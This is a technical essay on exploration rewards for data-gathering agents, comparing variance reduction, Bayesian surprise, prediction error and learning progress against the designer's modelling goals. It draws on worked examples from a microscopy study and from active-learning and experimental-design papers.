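# Exploration rewards based on changes in model uncertainty, and whether they serve the modelling goal

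## What is rewarded, and what does the designer want?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to act in ways that earn more reward over time. An exploration reward is given for gathering data, separately from any reward for completing a task. When the data are for building a model, the designer would ideally reward the agent for making the model accurate. But the model's true error is unknown during data gathering, so designers usually reward a proxy that they can compute. A common choice is how much each observation changes the model's uncertainty or its predictions. Whether an agent that earns a lot of this reward ends up with a good model depends largely on which change is rewarded and what the model is for.

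### A surface and a limited number of measurements

Kalinin (2026), in *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy*, works through a concrete case. At any chosen spot on a specimen, an electron microscope can either take an image of the surroundings, which shows how the particles on the surface lie, or record a spectrum of the energy that the beam's electrons lose there. The task is to predict, from the local image, the spectrum's total intensity between 0.52 and 0.70 electronvolts, so that a modest number of spectra can stand in for a complete map. Every operation takes time, and a campaign has 150 units of it, of which the initial measurements use 52.6. Kalinin ran these campaigns on stored data, so a complete map exists for checking the results, but the agent sees a value only after using some of its time to measure it.

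After $t$ measurements, the model makes predictions from its posterior, a probability distribution that reflects the data so far. For any input $x$, the posterior gives a posterior mean $\mu_t(x)$, which is the model's average prediction, and a predictive variance $v_t(x)$, which measures how widely its predictions spread.

A Gaussian process, a standard model for mapping problems, shows where the two numbers come from. It starts from a kernel $k(x,x')$, a function that states how closely the values at two locations should go together. Leaving out a constant for the prior average, the update in *Trajectory Optimization for Adaptive Informative Path Planning with Multimodal Sensing* (2024) is

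$$\mu_t(x)=k_x^\top (K+\nu I)^{-1}y,\qquad v_t(x)=k(x,x)-k_x^\top (K+\nu I)^{-1}k_x .$$

Here $y$ lists the measured values, $K$ holds the kernel values between every pair of measured locations, $k_x$ holds the kernel values between $x$ and each measured location, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\nu$ is the noise variance of a single measurement. The second formula does not contain $y$, so as long as the kernel and the noise level stay fixed, the variance depends on where the agent measured and not on the values it measured.

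The variance can also be unreliable when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters can represent the true process. Such a model can have low variance in places where it is badly wrong. A model is calibrated when its stated uncertainty matches the errors that occur. Kalinin warns that neither of the two neural models in the study is guaranteed to be calibrated once the inputs change or the agent picks its own samples.

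The exploration policy is the learned rule that chooses which observation to make next. In the microscope study, a fixed formula picks the location, while a trained controller decides whether to image or take a spectrum, how large a window to image and how slowly to scan. The goal is what the designer wants from the finished model, such as a low error over the whole specimen.

### Before the measurement and after it

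An acquisition score ranks possible observations before the agent makes any of them. For exploration, Kalinin's score for a candidate location is the square root of its predictive variance, divided by a fixed scale $s_0$ from the initial measurements, and the candidate with the highest score wins. The reward comes later. It compares the model before and after the action on a fixed panel of 32 images:

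$$r_t=\omega(N_t)\,[U_t-U_{t+1}],$$

where $U_t$ is the average predictive variance over the panel (in units of $s_0^2$) and $N_t$ is the number of spectra so far. The weight $\omega(N)=N/(N+N_0)$ starts small and climbs towards one, which keeps the reward low while the model has seen too little data for its uncertainty to mean much.

The score rates a single candidate, but the reward depends on a panel of 32 images, so a high score does not guarantee a high reward. The location with the highest variance may be atypical, and a spectrum taken there may not help with the images in the panel. Taking an image brings no immediate reward because it adds no spectrum to the model. It can only lead to a reward later, by making a more useful spectrum possible.

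Some rewards do have a matching score. *Bayesian surprise* measures how far an observation moves the model's beliefs, so, as *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) points out, it can be computed only after the beliefs have moved. But before acting, an agent can average it over the outcomes that are possible under its model, and that average is a score. Alternatively, the agent can act first, compute the resulting surprise, and use reinforcement learning to learn which actions tend to produce more of it.

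Kalinin measures the goal, global accuracy, separately from both the score and the reward. The measure is the root-mean-square error on 300 responses never given to the controller.

### Six rewards

Suppose the model's belief about a location has mean 10 and variance 4, and a measurement there has noise variance 1. After one measurement the variance is 0.8, whatever the reading. A reading of 15 moves the mean to 14, while a reading of 10 leaves it at 10.

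The signed fall in variance averages the change over a chosen set of inputs $Q$:

$$r=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q}\big[v_t(x)-v_{t+1}(x)\big].$$

The agent gains when the model becomes more certain about $Q$ and loses when it becomes less certain. Apart from the weight $\omega$, this is Kalinin's reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Graphs for Adaptive Informative Path Planning* (2024) trains a mapping policy with the same quantity, measured as the fall in the sum of a Gaussian process's variances, and traces it to a classical criterion for designing experiments. This reward telescopes, meaning that its undiscounted sum, in which later rewards count as much as early ones, depends only on the first and last state of belief, because every intermediate variance is added once and subtracted once. Kalinin's growing weight breaks this property, so the total reward in the microscope study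 does not equal the total fall in uncertainty.

Putting bars around each difference gives the absolute change in variance,

$$r=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q}\big|v_t(x)-v_{t+1}(x)\big|,$$

under which a rise in uncertainty earns as much as a fall of the same size. With a Gaussian process whose kernel and noise level stay fixed the bars make no difference, since the variance never rises. They matter for a model that re-estimates its own parameters. Kalinin refits the model from scratch after each spectrum, which can push the estimated uncertainty up, and he deliberately keeps the negative rewards that result.

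The absolute change in posterior mean ignores uncertainty and looks at the predictions:

$$r=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q}\big|\mu_{t+1}(x)-\mu_t(x)\big|.$$

This reward is large when an observation changes the model's answers, whether for better or worse. The most similar quantity is expected model change, which is used in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples a person should label. Expected model change is a score rather than a reward, and the algorithm picks the example whose label would change the model most, averaged over the labels possible under the model. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) analyse another similar quantity, the sum of the absolute changes in the probability of each possible world.

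The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares whole distributions. If $p_t(\theta)$ is the posterior over an unknown $\theta$, such as the parameters of the model, the reward is

$$r=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{t+1}\,\|\,p_t)=\sum_\theta p_{t+1}(\theta)\log\frac{p_{t+1}(\theta)}{p_t(\theta)},$$

which is large when the new beliefs put their weight where the old ones put little. Its roots are in statistics. In 1956 Lindley, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, built on Shannon's information theory to say how much an experiment tells about an unknown parameter. The quantity now goes by the name of information gain: the expected fall in entropy, where entropy measures how spread out a set of beliefs is. Itti and Baldi later gave the divergence between posterior and prior the name Bayesian surprise, and showed in 2009 that it attracts people's attention in moving natural scenes,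 as *A probabilistic tour of visual attention and gaze shift computational models* (2016) recounts.

*VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) turned Bayesian surprise into a reward for deep reinforcement learning, using a neural network that keeps a distribution over its weights. *VIME* also states that the divergence, averaged over the possible next observations, equals the information gain, which is Lindley's quantity. In the example, a reading of 15 gives a divergence of about 2.40 (in natural-log units) and a reading of 10 gives 0.40, while the average over all the readings the model predicts is 0.80. The reward for a single observation can therefore be much larger or smaller than the expected information gain.

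Prediction error is simpler, since it needs no posterior:

$$r=\big|y-\mu_t(x)\big|.$$

The agent's reward increases with the distance between the prediction and the reading. A close variant is surprisal, $-\log p_t(y\mid x)$, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the outcome. In a short history of his own work, Schmidhuber dates rewards for predictor errors to 1990 and rewards for predictor improvements to 1991.

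Those improvements are learning progress, the fall in a model's prediction error over recent experience. In the one-step form that Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, attribute to Schmidhuber, the two errors belong to the same observation, before and after the model trains on it:

$$r=\big|y-\mu_t(x)\big|-\big|y-\mu_{t+1}(x)\big|.$$

The agent's reward is the amount by which an update to its model reduces the model's error. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, described a controller that maximises the expected rate of change in the reliability of the model's predictions. *Subjective functions* (2025) credits Oudeyer and colleagues (2007) with an agent that seeks states where it expects squared error to fall.

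| Reward | Reading of 15 | Reading of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed fall in variance | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Absolute change in variance | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Absolute change in posterior mean | 4 | 0 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 2.40 | 0.40 |
| Prediction error | 5 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 4 | 0 |

When the reading is 10, as predicted, three of the six rewards are zero, even though the model ends up exactly as certain as it would after a reading of 15. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022), which sorts 18 definitions from neuroscience and machine learning, similarly distinguishes surprise as a mismatch between prediction and observation from surprise as a change of belief.

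Many of the experiments with these rewards come from surprise-based deep reinforcement learning, where the aim is mostly to earn external reward. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam and Sastry, 2017) tested surprisal and learning progress on simulated robots that received an external reward only after some rare success. Without a bonus, the median score was zero on every task. Agents rewarded for surprisal did well on all the tasks, whereas one-step learning progress worked on two and faltered on the others. On the easiest task, the model of the dynamics converged so early that the learning-progress reward was identically zero. Houthooft and colleagues also measured external reward. These results show that a bonus can help an agent find a distant reward, but they are at best indirect evidence about the accuracy of the model it learns.

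### What more data can remove

Uncertainty about an observation has a reducible (epistemic) part, which more data can remove, and an irreducible (aleatoric) part, which is randomness that no data can remove. In the example, a second measurement at the same location would reduce the variance of the underlying value from 0.8 to 0.44, and further measurements would bring it towards zero. The instrument's noise variance would stay at 1, so the next reading would remain uncertain even if the underlying value were known exactly.

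*Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues, 2022) uses the roll of a die to distinguish surprisal from Bayesian surprise. A roll has high surprisal however many rolls the model has seen, but its Bayesian surprise should be low once the model has nothing left to learn about the die. Which rewards attract an agent to noise in practice is a harder question.

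The line between reducible and irreducible error also depends on the model. Bhaskara and Wang define a noise floor as the error that remains once training has converged. For an ideal model, that error comes only from randomness, but a network of limited capacity also has error from structure it cannot represent, which a more capable model could reduce.

### The goals behind the reward

Low average error is the most familiar goal. If $f(x)$ is the true value and the campaign ends at time $T$, the designer wants a small average of $(f(x)-\mu_T(x))^2$ over all inputs in the domain.

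Often the designer cares about the model's accuracy at only some locations. *Hierarchical Informative Path Planning via Graph Guidance and Trajectory Optimization* (2026) considers a robot that must move among obstacles while it measures an unknown field. The paper fixes a finite set of test locations in advance and counts only the error there. It treats this error as equivalent to the sum of the posterior variances at those locations, which makes the proxy and the goal the same by assumption. In general, the designer has to specify where people will use the model, because accuracy elsewhere doesn't make up for error in those places.

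A third designer may want the best item and care little about the map. In the microscope study, this means finding the spot with the strongest response, and the measure is the gap between the strongest response in the dataset and the best one the agent has measured. The agent can observe its own success, and Kalinin directly rewards each new record. The best policies for this goal can differ from the best ones for accuracy. With a random forest as the model, sampling where predictions were high found stronger responses, while sampling where uncertainty was high gave lower error across the specimen.

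Finally, the model may exist to support a decision, such as whether to accept a batch of material. An error then matters only if it changes the decision. Suppose the batch passes if its average response exceeds 50. If the model already places the average above 80 with certainty, further precision cannot change the decision, however much uncertainty it removes. Lindley explicitly set this goal aside, and his measure is for experiments that aim to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach decisions.

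What is rewarded is still linked to what the designer wants. Viteri and colleagues compare two policies by asking whether the record that one collects could, after some random processing, reproduce the record that the other would have collected, in every world that might be the actual one. If it can, to within some error, a decision maker who uses the first record instead of the second loses at most that error in expected payoff (on a scale from 0 to 1). If the error is zero, the first policy is at least as good for every decision. In many pairs, though, each policy learns something that the other misses, so neither is better for every decision, and the designer has to say which decision matters.

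### Misalignment

A reward and a goal are misaligned when some policy scores higher on the reward and lower on the goal than another policy available to the agent. Write $R(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect and $G(\pi)$ for how well the finished model serves the goal, with higher values better. Misalignment then means that there are policies $A$ and $B$, with the same budget, such that

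$$R(A)>R(B)\quad\text{and}\quad G(A)<G(B).$$

The definition is about how policies are ordered, so doubling every reward changes nothing. It also refers to a particular goal, since the same reward may order policies correctly for average error but wrongly for finding the best item. The definition does not measure how much harm a reversal does. A reversal between two poor policies may never affect a trained agent, but a reversal among the top-ranked policies means that better training makes the outcome worse.

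Viteri and colleagues give an example in which the reward that adds up absolute changes in probability favours the policy that learns less. One policy learns four unknown bits at once. Another learns three of them in sequence and never learns the fourth, yet it earns more. They study the policies that maximise each reward exactly, so an agent's failure to learn its task cannot explain the result.

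## Why not reward lower error directly?

The most direct reward for lowering error is $E_t-E_{t+1}$, where $E_t$ is the model's average squared error over the domain after $t$ measurements. These rewards add up to the total fall in error, so the policy with the highest total reward also produces the model with the lowest error. But computing $E_t$ requires the true value at every input, and an agent that had those values would have no reason to measure anything. Kalinin's microscope controller also had no access to the true error.

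### Setting some measurements aside

The agent can estimate the error by measuring a few locations and keeping those readings out of the model. If a campaign has room for 60 measurements, using 20 for validation leaves 40 for the model, and the estimate is still rough. If the errors follow a normal distribution around zero, the mean squared error over $n$ random locations has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$, which is about 32% for 20 locations. Reducing it to 5% would take 800 locations. Comparing the error at the same locations before and after each new measurement helps, because much of the sampling error cancels in the difference. But the effect of one measurement may be small, and noise in the validation readings does not fully cancel.

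Reusing the same validation locations causes a worse problem. Suppose the map has 1,000 locations and the agent earns reward for lower error at 20 of them. It does best by measuring right beside each of the 20. The validation error then falls almost to zero, while the model may have improved very little at the other 980 locations. The policy has overfitted to the validation set. Using a fresh validation set each time would prevent this, but each new set would require another 20 measurements.

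Overfitting can also come from the designer's choices. If someone tries 100 equally good policies, and each validation score has an independent, normally distributed error, the best score will on average be about 2.5 standard errors better than the policy's true performance. The usual remedy is to choose a policy on one set of data and measure its performance on another. *Learning Source Acquisition Policies by Offline Planning* (2026), for example, uses validation data to choose among four candidates for each type of learned policy, then measures performance on test data.

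### Training where the answers are known

The alternative is to train the policy on problems with known answers, either simulated problems or finished datasets, and then use it on the new problem. The reward can depend on the true answers because it is needed only during training, but the policy must never see them. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) calls a policy deployable if it acts only on what it has observed so far. The paper's system acquires measurements about a case one at a time before classifying it.

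Accuracy is awkward to optimise even when the answers are available. It depends on the policy only through the discrete set of measurements the policy acquires, so there is no gradient to follow. The value of a measurement also depends on the classifier that will use it and on the remaining budget. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* avoids this by using the complete training records to compute how much each candidate measurement would change the classifier's error. It then trains a deployable policy to imitate the resulting order.

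Reinforcement learning is another way around the missing gradient, since it needs only a score for the choices that the policy tried. Pang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning Transferable Active Learning Policies by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it to learn which examples a person should label. At each step, a policy network assigns a probability to every unlabelled example and draws one. The training program looks up its label, retrains a simple two-class classifier, and computes the reward

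$$r_t=\mathrm{Acc}_t-\mathrm{Acc}_{t-1},$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_t$ is the classifier's accuracy on a test split after query $t$. An episode has 20 queries, and training makes the choices that led to high total reward more likely. A discount factor of 0.99 makes early gains count slightly more than late ones.

Computing the reward requires labels, so the policy is useful only if it also works on datasets without them. Datasets have different numbers of features, so one fixed network cannot take them all as input. Pang and colleagues therefore added a meta network, which summarises each feature in histograms and uses these to generate the policy network's first layer. The policy also receives two hand-made features for each example, one based on the classifier's uncertainty and one on distance. The agent can therefore use uncertainty as an input, but it is not rewarded for reducing it.

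The experiment used 14 public datasets, training on 13 and testing on the one left out. The scores below are areas under the curve of accuracy against number of labels, in percent, averaged over datasets.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Learned policy, on its training datasets | 72.98 |
| Learned policy, on the held-out dataset | 70.94 |
| Learned policy without the meta network, held-out | 70.19 |
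| Uncertainty sampling | 69.41 |
| Random choice | 68.21 |

On the 14 held-out datasets, the learned policy beat uncertainty sampling, which asks for the label the classifier is least sure of, in ten cases and did worse than random choice in one. Its average lead over uncertainty sampling was about 3.6 points on the training datasets and 1.5 on the held-out ones, a drop of more than half. Pang and colleagues give no error bars for these averages. Two of the datasets, *diabetes* and *pima*, have identical scores for three of the older methods, which suggests that they are versions of the same data and that neither was new to the policy. Leaving both out barely changes the average lead.

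Pang and colleagues also varied the number of training datasets from one to 13. As the number increased, performance fell on the training datasets and rose on held-out ones. A policy can evidently overfit its training problems, as it can overfit a validation set, and more variety among the problems reduces this overfitting.

### Rewards for better decisions and predictions

Much of the later work trains in simulators. In *Deep Adaptive Design*, Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021) trained a network in advance to choose experiments, so each choice takes milliseconds during the live experiment. This approach is called amortised because it spreads one large computation over many later uses. Their training objective was still information gain.

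Huang, Acerbi and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making*, replaced it with the quality of a decision. In one of their tasks, the system consults simulated records of earlier patients and then recommends one of four treatments for a new patient. Let $u(y,a)$ be the utility of decision $a$ when the outcomes are $y$, and let $q_t$ be the model's predictions after $t$ queries. The reward is

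$$r_t=\max_a \mathbb{E}_{q_t}[u(y,a)]-\max_a \mathbb{E}_{q_{t-1}}[u(y,a)],$$

the rise in the expected utility of the best available decision.

This reward can be negative even when a decision improves. Suppose the model gives treatment A a 0.7 chance of success and treatment B a 0.6 chance, and a new record lowers A to 0.5. The best option's predicted chance of success falls from 0.7 to 0.6, so the reward is −0.1, although the doctor now avoids the worse treatment. If the model is coherent, the reward is never negative when averaged over all the records the model considers possible. A more serious weakness is that the expectation uses the network's own predictions, even though the simulator holds the true outcomes. The true outcomes affect the reward only through the training of those predictions, so a network that wrongly predicts good outcomes for its decisions can still earn reward.

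On 100 test patients, the method made a larger share of correct decisions than five alternatives. It chose a query in 0.015 seconds, while the two alternatives that target the treatment decision most closely took 572 and 1,558 seconds. Training took around 10 hours on a graphics processor, which is about as long as six campaigns of ten queries with the faster of those two alternatives, ignoring the difference in hardware. Plain uncertainty sampling takes only 29 seconds per campaign, so training is worthwhile compared with that method only if it leads to better decisions.

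A year later, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ALINE*, put the true answers into the reward. Each training episode draws a function from the simulator and records its true values $y^\star_m$ at $M$ target inputs $x^\star_m$. A single network makes the predictions and chooses the queries, and for each query the agent earns

$$r_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big[\log q_t(y^\star_m\mid x^\star_m)-\log q_{t-1}(y^\star_m\mid x^\star_m)\big].$$

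The agent receives reward when the network assigns more probability to what is true. On average, the total reward is a lower bound on the information gained about predictions at the targets.

In the earlier example, the model's estimate has a mean of 10 and a variance of 4. Suppose the true value is 15, but a faulty reading of 10 leaves the mean unchanged and cuts the variance to 0.8. A reward based on the signed fall in variance is 3.2, while a reward based on the change in the true value's log-probability is about −11.7, because the model has become more confident in a wrong answer. A reward can include this penalty only if it is calculated using the true value.

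The resulting system, ALINE, was trained on synthetic functions drawn from Gaussian processes. Its error on new functions of the same kind was comparable to that of the best conventional methods. It had lower error than all the conventional methods on three of four benchmark functions that it had not been trained on.

*Efficient Adaptive Data Acquisition via Pretrained Belief Representations* (Huang, Huang et al., 2026) introduces POLAR, which trains a small policy network on top of a large model already trained to predict from tables of data. For prediction tasks, POLAR keeps the log-probability reward but weights it so that accuracy at high values matters most. On functions like the training ones, its weighted root-mean-square error was 0.09, against 0.11 for the best alternative, a difference well within the reported uncertainty. On unseen benchmark functions, the error was 0.05 for POLAR,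 0.15 for the best alternative and 0.45 for uncertainty sampling. The alternatives all predict with Gaussian processes, so these gaps combine the effect of better queries with that of a different predictor.

Two further tests separate the policy's effect from the predictor's by pairing the same fine-tuned predictor with either the learned policy or a standard acquisition score. One test is a search for good settings for machine-learning models. The other is a search for molecules predicted to bind strongly to a protein, with eight proteins used for training and six for testing. The learned policy did better in both. The goal in these tests is to find the best item, so the reward is the best value found, which an agent can also observe in a real campaign. The protein test is a fairly easy test of transfer because all 14 proteins belong to one family and share a similar binding pocket.

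Training with these rewards is still approximate. POLAR rewards each query only for its immediate gain, so a query whose benefit comes later may get too little credit.

### From the training problems to the real one

Write $G_P(\pi)$ for how well policy $\pi$ serves the goal on average over the training problems, and $G_Q(\pi)$ for the same average over the problems it will meet in use. Training aims to maximise $G_P$, but the designer wants a high $G_Q$. The training score is therefore a proxy reward itself, and it is misaligned whenever one policy beats another on the training problems and loses to it on the real ones. Suppose the two averages differ by at most $\delta$ for every policy. If $\pi_P$ is the best policy in training and $\pi_Q$ the best in use, then

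$$G_Q(\pi_P)\ \ge\ G_P(\pi_P)-\delta\ \ge\ G_P(\pi_Q)-\delta\ \ge\ G_Q(\pi_Q)-2\delta .$$

The loss from training on the wrong problems is at most $2\delta$. This is reassuring if the simulator closely matches reality, but usually nobody knows $\delta$.

Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *Step-DAD*, show how large the loss can be. They trained a policy to locate a hidden source by choosing ten places to measure its signal. The training sources came from one prior distribution and the test sources from others. As the test prior moved further from the training prior, the fixed policy's information gain fell to essentially zero. Step-DAD pauses during the experiment, updates the distribution over sources with the real data, and trains the policy further on simulations drawn from that distribution. Its information gain stayed positive throughout. It also had a higher gain when the priors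 matched (7.76 against 7.04), so part of the fixed policy's shortfall came from imperfect training.

This test measures information gain, not error, and the formula linking the source to the signal was correct throughout. A wrong formula would be harder to repair because Step-DAD also uses it to interpret the real data. Hedman and colleagues call this a double reliance on the model, which both generates the training experiments and determines how informative they seem. A reward based on true answers removes only part of this reliance, since in simulation the "true" answers come from the simulator. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) points out that design methods commonly assume the model used to value an observation is also the one that generates the data.

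How well a policy handles a change in the statistical model depends partly on how it was trained. Barlas and Salako (2025), in *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design*, trained policies with several algorithms and then changed the model behind the experiments. Algorithms that used ensembles of networks or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, handled the change better. Larger changes usually call for retraining. *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* (2026) reports a policy that beat both fixed plans and plans re-optimised during the experiment on four systems, but a significant shift in the prior means retraining it, which takes hours of supercomputer time.

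Finished datasets contain real answers, which avoids the simulator's errors, but they have gaps. A hospital's records, for example, lack the results of tests that no doctor ordered. *Learning-To-Measure* (2025) therefore prevents the policy from choosing measurements that are missing from the records during training. The restriction is necessary, but it means the policy cannot learn from those records how useful a missing test would have been.

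The trade looks best for a laboratory that runs many similar campaigns and has an archive or a well-tested simulator. It can spread the training effort over those campaigns and estimate the loss in transfer by holding out whole problems, as Pang and colleagues did, with uncertainty sampling as the baseline. Their 1.5-point lead over that baseline suggests that the gain may be modest. For a single specimen of an unfamiliar material, there may be no comparable problems to train on, and the designer would have to invent them. A reward based on the model's own uncertainty is then probably more practical, provided the uncertainty falls where the error does.

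## When does lower uncertainty mean lower error?

Uncertainty and error fall together exactly if the model is correct and the designer cares about squared error. A correct model here means that the true value $f(x)$ behaves like a random draw from the model's prior (its beliefs before any data) and that the readings have the noise the model assumes. After $t$ measurements, a prediction $a$ then has an expected squared error of

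$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[(f(x)-a)^2\big]=v_t(x)+(\mu_t(x)-a)^2,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_t$ averages over the values that remain possible under the posterior. The second term vanishes when the prediction is the posterior mean, which leaves an expected error of $v_t(x)$, the predictive variance. If the designer wants to predict a new noisy reading and not the underlying value, the expected error is $v_t(x)+\nu$. The agent cannot change the noise variance $\nu$, so it has no effect on which policy is best.

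The next measurement will probably move the posterior mean, but the agent cannot expect it to move in any particular direction. If it could, the mean would already be in the wrong place. The law of total variance then gives

$$v_t(x)=\mathbb{E}_t[v_{t+1}(x)]+\mathbb{E}_t\big[(\mu_{t+1}(x)-\mu_t(x))^2\big].$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty the agent expects to remain after the measurement. The second is the average squared movement of the mean, which equals the expected fall in variance. *Bayesian Active Learning of (small) Quantile Sets through Expected Estimator Modification* (2025) uses the same law to calculate how much a new observation should reduce a Gaussian process's total variance.

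Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the agent takes one reading $y$ with noise variance 1. The prior and the reading get equal weight because their variances are equal, so the mean moves to $y/2$ and the variance falls to 0.5. Before the measurement, $y$ has variance 2, half from the unknown value and half from the noise, so $y/2$ has variance $2/4=0.5$. The expected squared movement of the mean is therefore 0.5, the same as the fall in variance. The expected absolute movement is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\times\sqrt{0.5}$, about 0.56.

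The expected absolute movement of a prediction grows with the square root of the fall in variance, so rewarding it can change the agent's choice when there are several locations to learn about. Suppose observation A would cut the variance by 0.5 at one location, while B would cut it by 0.2 at each of two. A removes more variance in total, 0.5 against 0.4. But the expected absolute movements add up to 0.56 for A and 0.71 for B, so an agent rewarded for absolute movement would choose B.

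### On average, but not every time

In the example, the variance falls to 0.5 whatever the reading is, but the actual squared error goes up in about 35% of cases. This happens mostly when the prior mean was already close to the true value and the noise pulls the estimate away from it. Larger improvements in the other cases bring the average squared error down from 1 to 0.5.

The movement of the mean also varies a great deal. *Changes in Utility as Information*, which DeGroot presented in 1984, derives its distribution for Gaussian beliefs. With the numbers above, half of all readings produce a squared movement below 0.23, and one in twenty produces more than 1.92. The movement tends to be large when the prior mean was badly wrong. Its expected square is 0.25 if the true value equals the prior mean and 1.25 if it is two standard deviations away.

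This makes the fall in variance a steadier training signal than the squared movement, even though the two have the same average. In the example, the fall in variance is always 0.5, while the squared movement averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.71. However, DeGroot suggests using the observed movement to judge whether the model is reasonable, by comparing it with its predicted distribution. A single surprising movement isn't enough to tell whether the prior or the measurement model is wrong.

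With other kinds of belief, an observation can raise the variance. Suppose a quantity is either 0 or 1, and the model gives 1 a probability of 0.1, so the variance is 0.09. A reading that is six times as likely if the quantity is 1 raises the probability to 0.4 and the variance to 0.24, so a reward equal to the signed fall in variance would be −0.15. DeGroot argues that such an observation does not contain negative information, since it shows that the earlier confidence may have been misplaced. He instead measures how much lower the expected error of the new best estimate is than that of the old one, with both calculated under the new beliefs. For squared error, this is the squared change in the mean, here $(0.4-0.1)^2=0.09$.

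The two measures differ for this reading but have the same average over all possible readings. The designer can use either one, as long as the first measure's negative values are kept. Replacing them with zero, or with their absolute values, would raise the average reward above the expected fall in error. Kalinin avoids this problem in the microscope study by keeping the negative rewards.

### From one location to a whole map

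A measurement at location $p$ also tells a Gaussian process something about other locations. Let $k_t(q,p)$ be the posterior covariance between $q$ and $p$, which is the kernel value $k(q,p)$ updated with the data so far. As *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Residual Dynamics for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) sets out, measuring at $p$ reduces the variance at $q$ by

$$\Delta_t(q,p)=\frac{k_t(q,p)^2}{k_t(p,p)+\nu}.$$

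Like the variance, this reduction does not depend on the reading, so the agent can compute it in advance. Averaging $\Delta_t(q,p)$ over the locations $q$ where the designer wants accuracy gives the integrated variance reduction, an acquisition score that matches average squared error, at least one step ahead.

The location with the highest variance does not always have the highest score. Suppose location A has variance 1 and no covariance with any other location, while B and its four neighbours each have variance 0.8 and a covariance of 0.6 with one another. With noise variance 1, measuring at A removes 0.5 from the total variance. Measuring at B removes 0.36 at B itself and 0.2 at each neighbour, for a total of 1.16. Measuring at A, the most uncertain location, therefore removes less than half as much variance as measuring at B.

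*Active Learning with Statistical Models* (Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan, 1996) tested this kind of score on a simulated robot arm, where the task was to predict the position of the arm's tip from its two joint angles. At each step, the program drew 64 random reference points from the inputs that mattered. From 64 candidate measurements, it then chose the one predicted to leave the lowest average variance over those points. With a model built from 60 Gaussian distributions, the squared error was consistently about a third of the error from random measurements. A second model, which fits a local regression around each query, also had significantly lower error than it did with random measurements.

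These results are encouraging, but they come from one small problem, and random choice is a weak baseline. The variance in the study also has a slightly different meaning, which is how much a prediction would change if the same inputs produced new readings. Cohn and colleagues split the squared error into noise, squared bias and this variance, then assume the bias is small enough to ignore. They warn that the method can leave significant errors when the bias is larger. Even in the successful test with 60 Gaussians, error improved by more than the estimated variance did, so the two were not equal in practice.

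### Each loss has its own measure of uncertainty

Variance is the right measure of uncertainty for squared error. A designer who wants good probabilities instead of good point estimates can use log loss, which is the surprisal of the correct answer, $-\log p(\text{truth})$. If the model is correct, its expected log loss is the entropy of its beliefs, so the expected fall in log loss is the expected fall in entropy, which is information gain.

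For one Gaussian unknown, information gain is $\tfrac12\ln(v_t/v_{t+1})$, or about 0.35 in the example with prior variance 1. It ranks measurements of that unknown in the same order as the fall in variance. The order can change when the measurements concern different unknowns, because information gain depends on the ratio of the variances, not their difference. Cutting one variance from 4 to 2 gives an information gain of 0.35, while cutting another from 0.04 to 0.01 gives 0.69. A designer who cares about squared error would still much prefer the first, because it reduces expected squared error by 2 and the second reduces it by only 0.03.

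Information gain is appealing because it lets the designer plan experiments without specifying a loss function, as MacKay (1992) notes of earlier work by Lindley and others. The designer still has to choose what the information should be about. In *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, MacKay considers three possibilities, each of which leads to a different criterion: the model's parameters, its predictions in a limited region, and which of several models is right.

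DeGroot doubts that a designer can avoid choosing a loss. For any decision problem, he defines the value of a set of beliefs as the expected utility of the best decision under them. With squared error this value is minus the variance, and with log loss it is minus the entropy. If all that matters is guessing the right answer from a list, the value is the probability of the most likely answer. Choosing entropy therefore has the same effect as choosing log loss, even if the designer doesn't think of it that way.

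*Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth, 2026) derives the matching score from the loss. The method covers a broad family of losses, including some that give certain errors more weight. In one experiment, a Gaussian process learned a one-dimensional function from three initial readings and 25 chosen ones. One test used ordinary squared error, and the other gave much more weight to errors where the function was high. The table shows average losses over 25 runs.

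| How the program chose readings | Squared error | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.92 | 343 |
| Expected variance reduction | 0.34 | 107 |
| Weighted variance reduction | 1.59 | 72 |

Each score did best on the loss it matched. On ordinary squared error, the weighted score did worse than random choice, although the model and its updates were the same throughout. In a test on property prices, Huang and colleagues compared squared error with a loss that penalizes large overestimates more heavily than underestimates. Again, each score did best on the loss it matched, often by a factor of about ten.

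### What the agreement depends on

Let $U_t$ be the average predictive variance over the inputs that matter to the designer, and let the agent earn $U_t-U_{t+1}$ for each of $T$ measurements. For a policy $\pi$,

$$\text{expected final error}=\mathbb{E}_\pi[U_T]=U_0-\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(U_t-U_{t+1})\Big]=U_0-R(\pi).$$

The starting uncertainty $U_0$ is the same for every policy, so a policy with a higher expected reward must have a lower expected error, and the reward cannot be misaligned with the goal. This holds even if the agent uses earlier readings to choose each location, because the posterior already accounts for those readings. But the argument relies on several assumptions.

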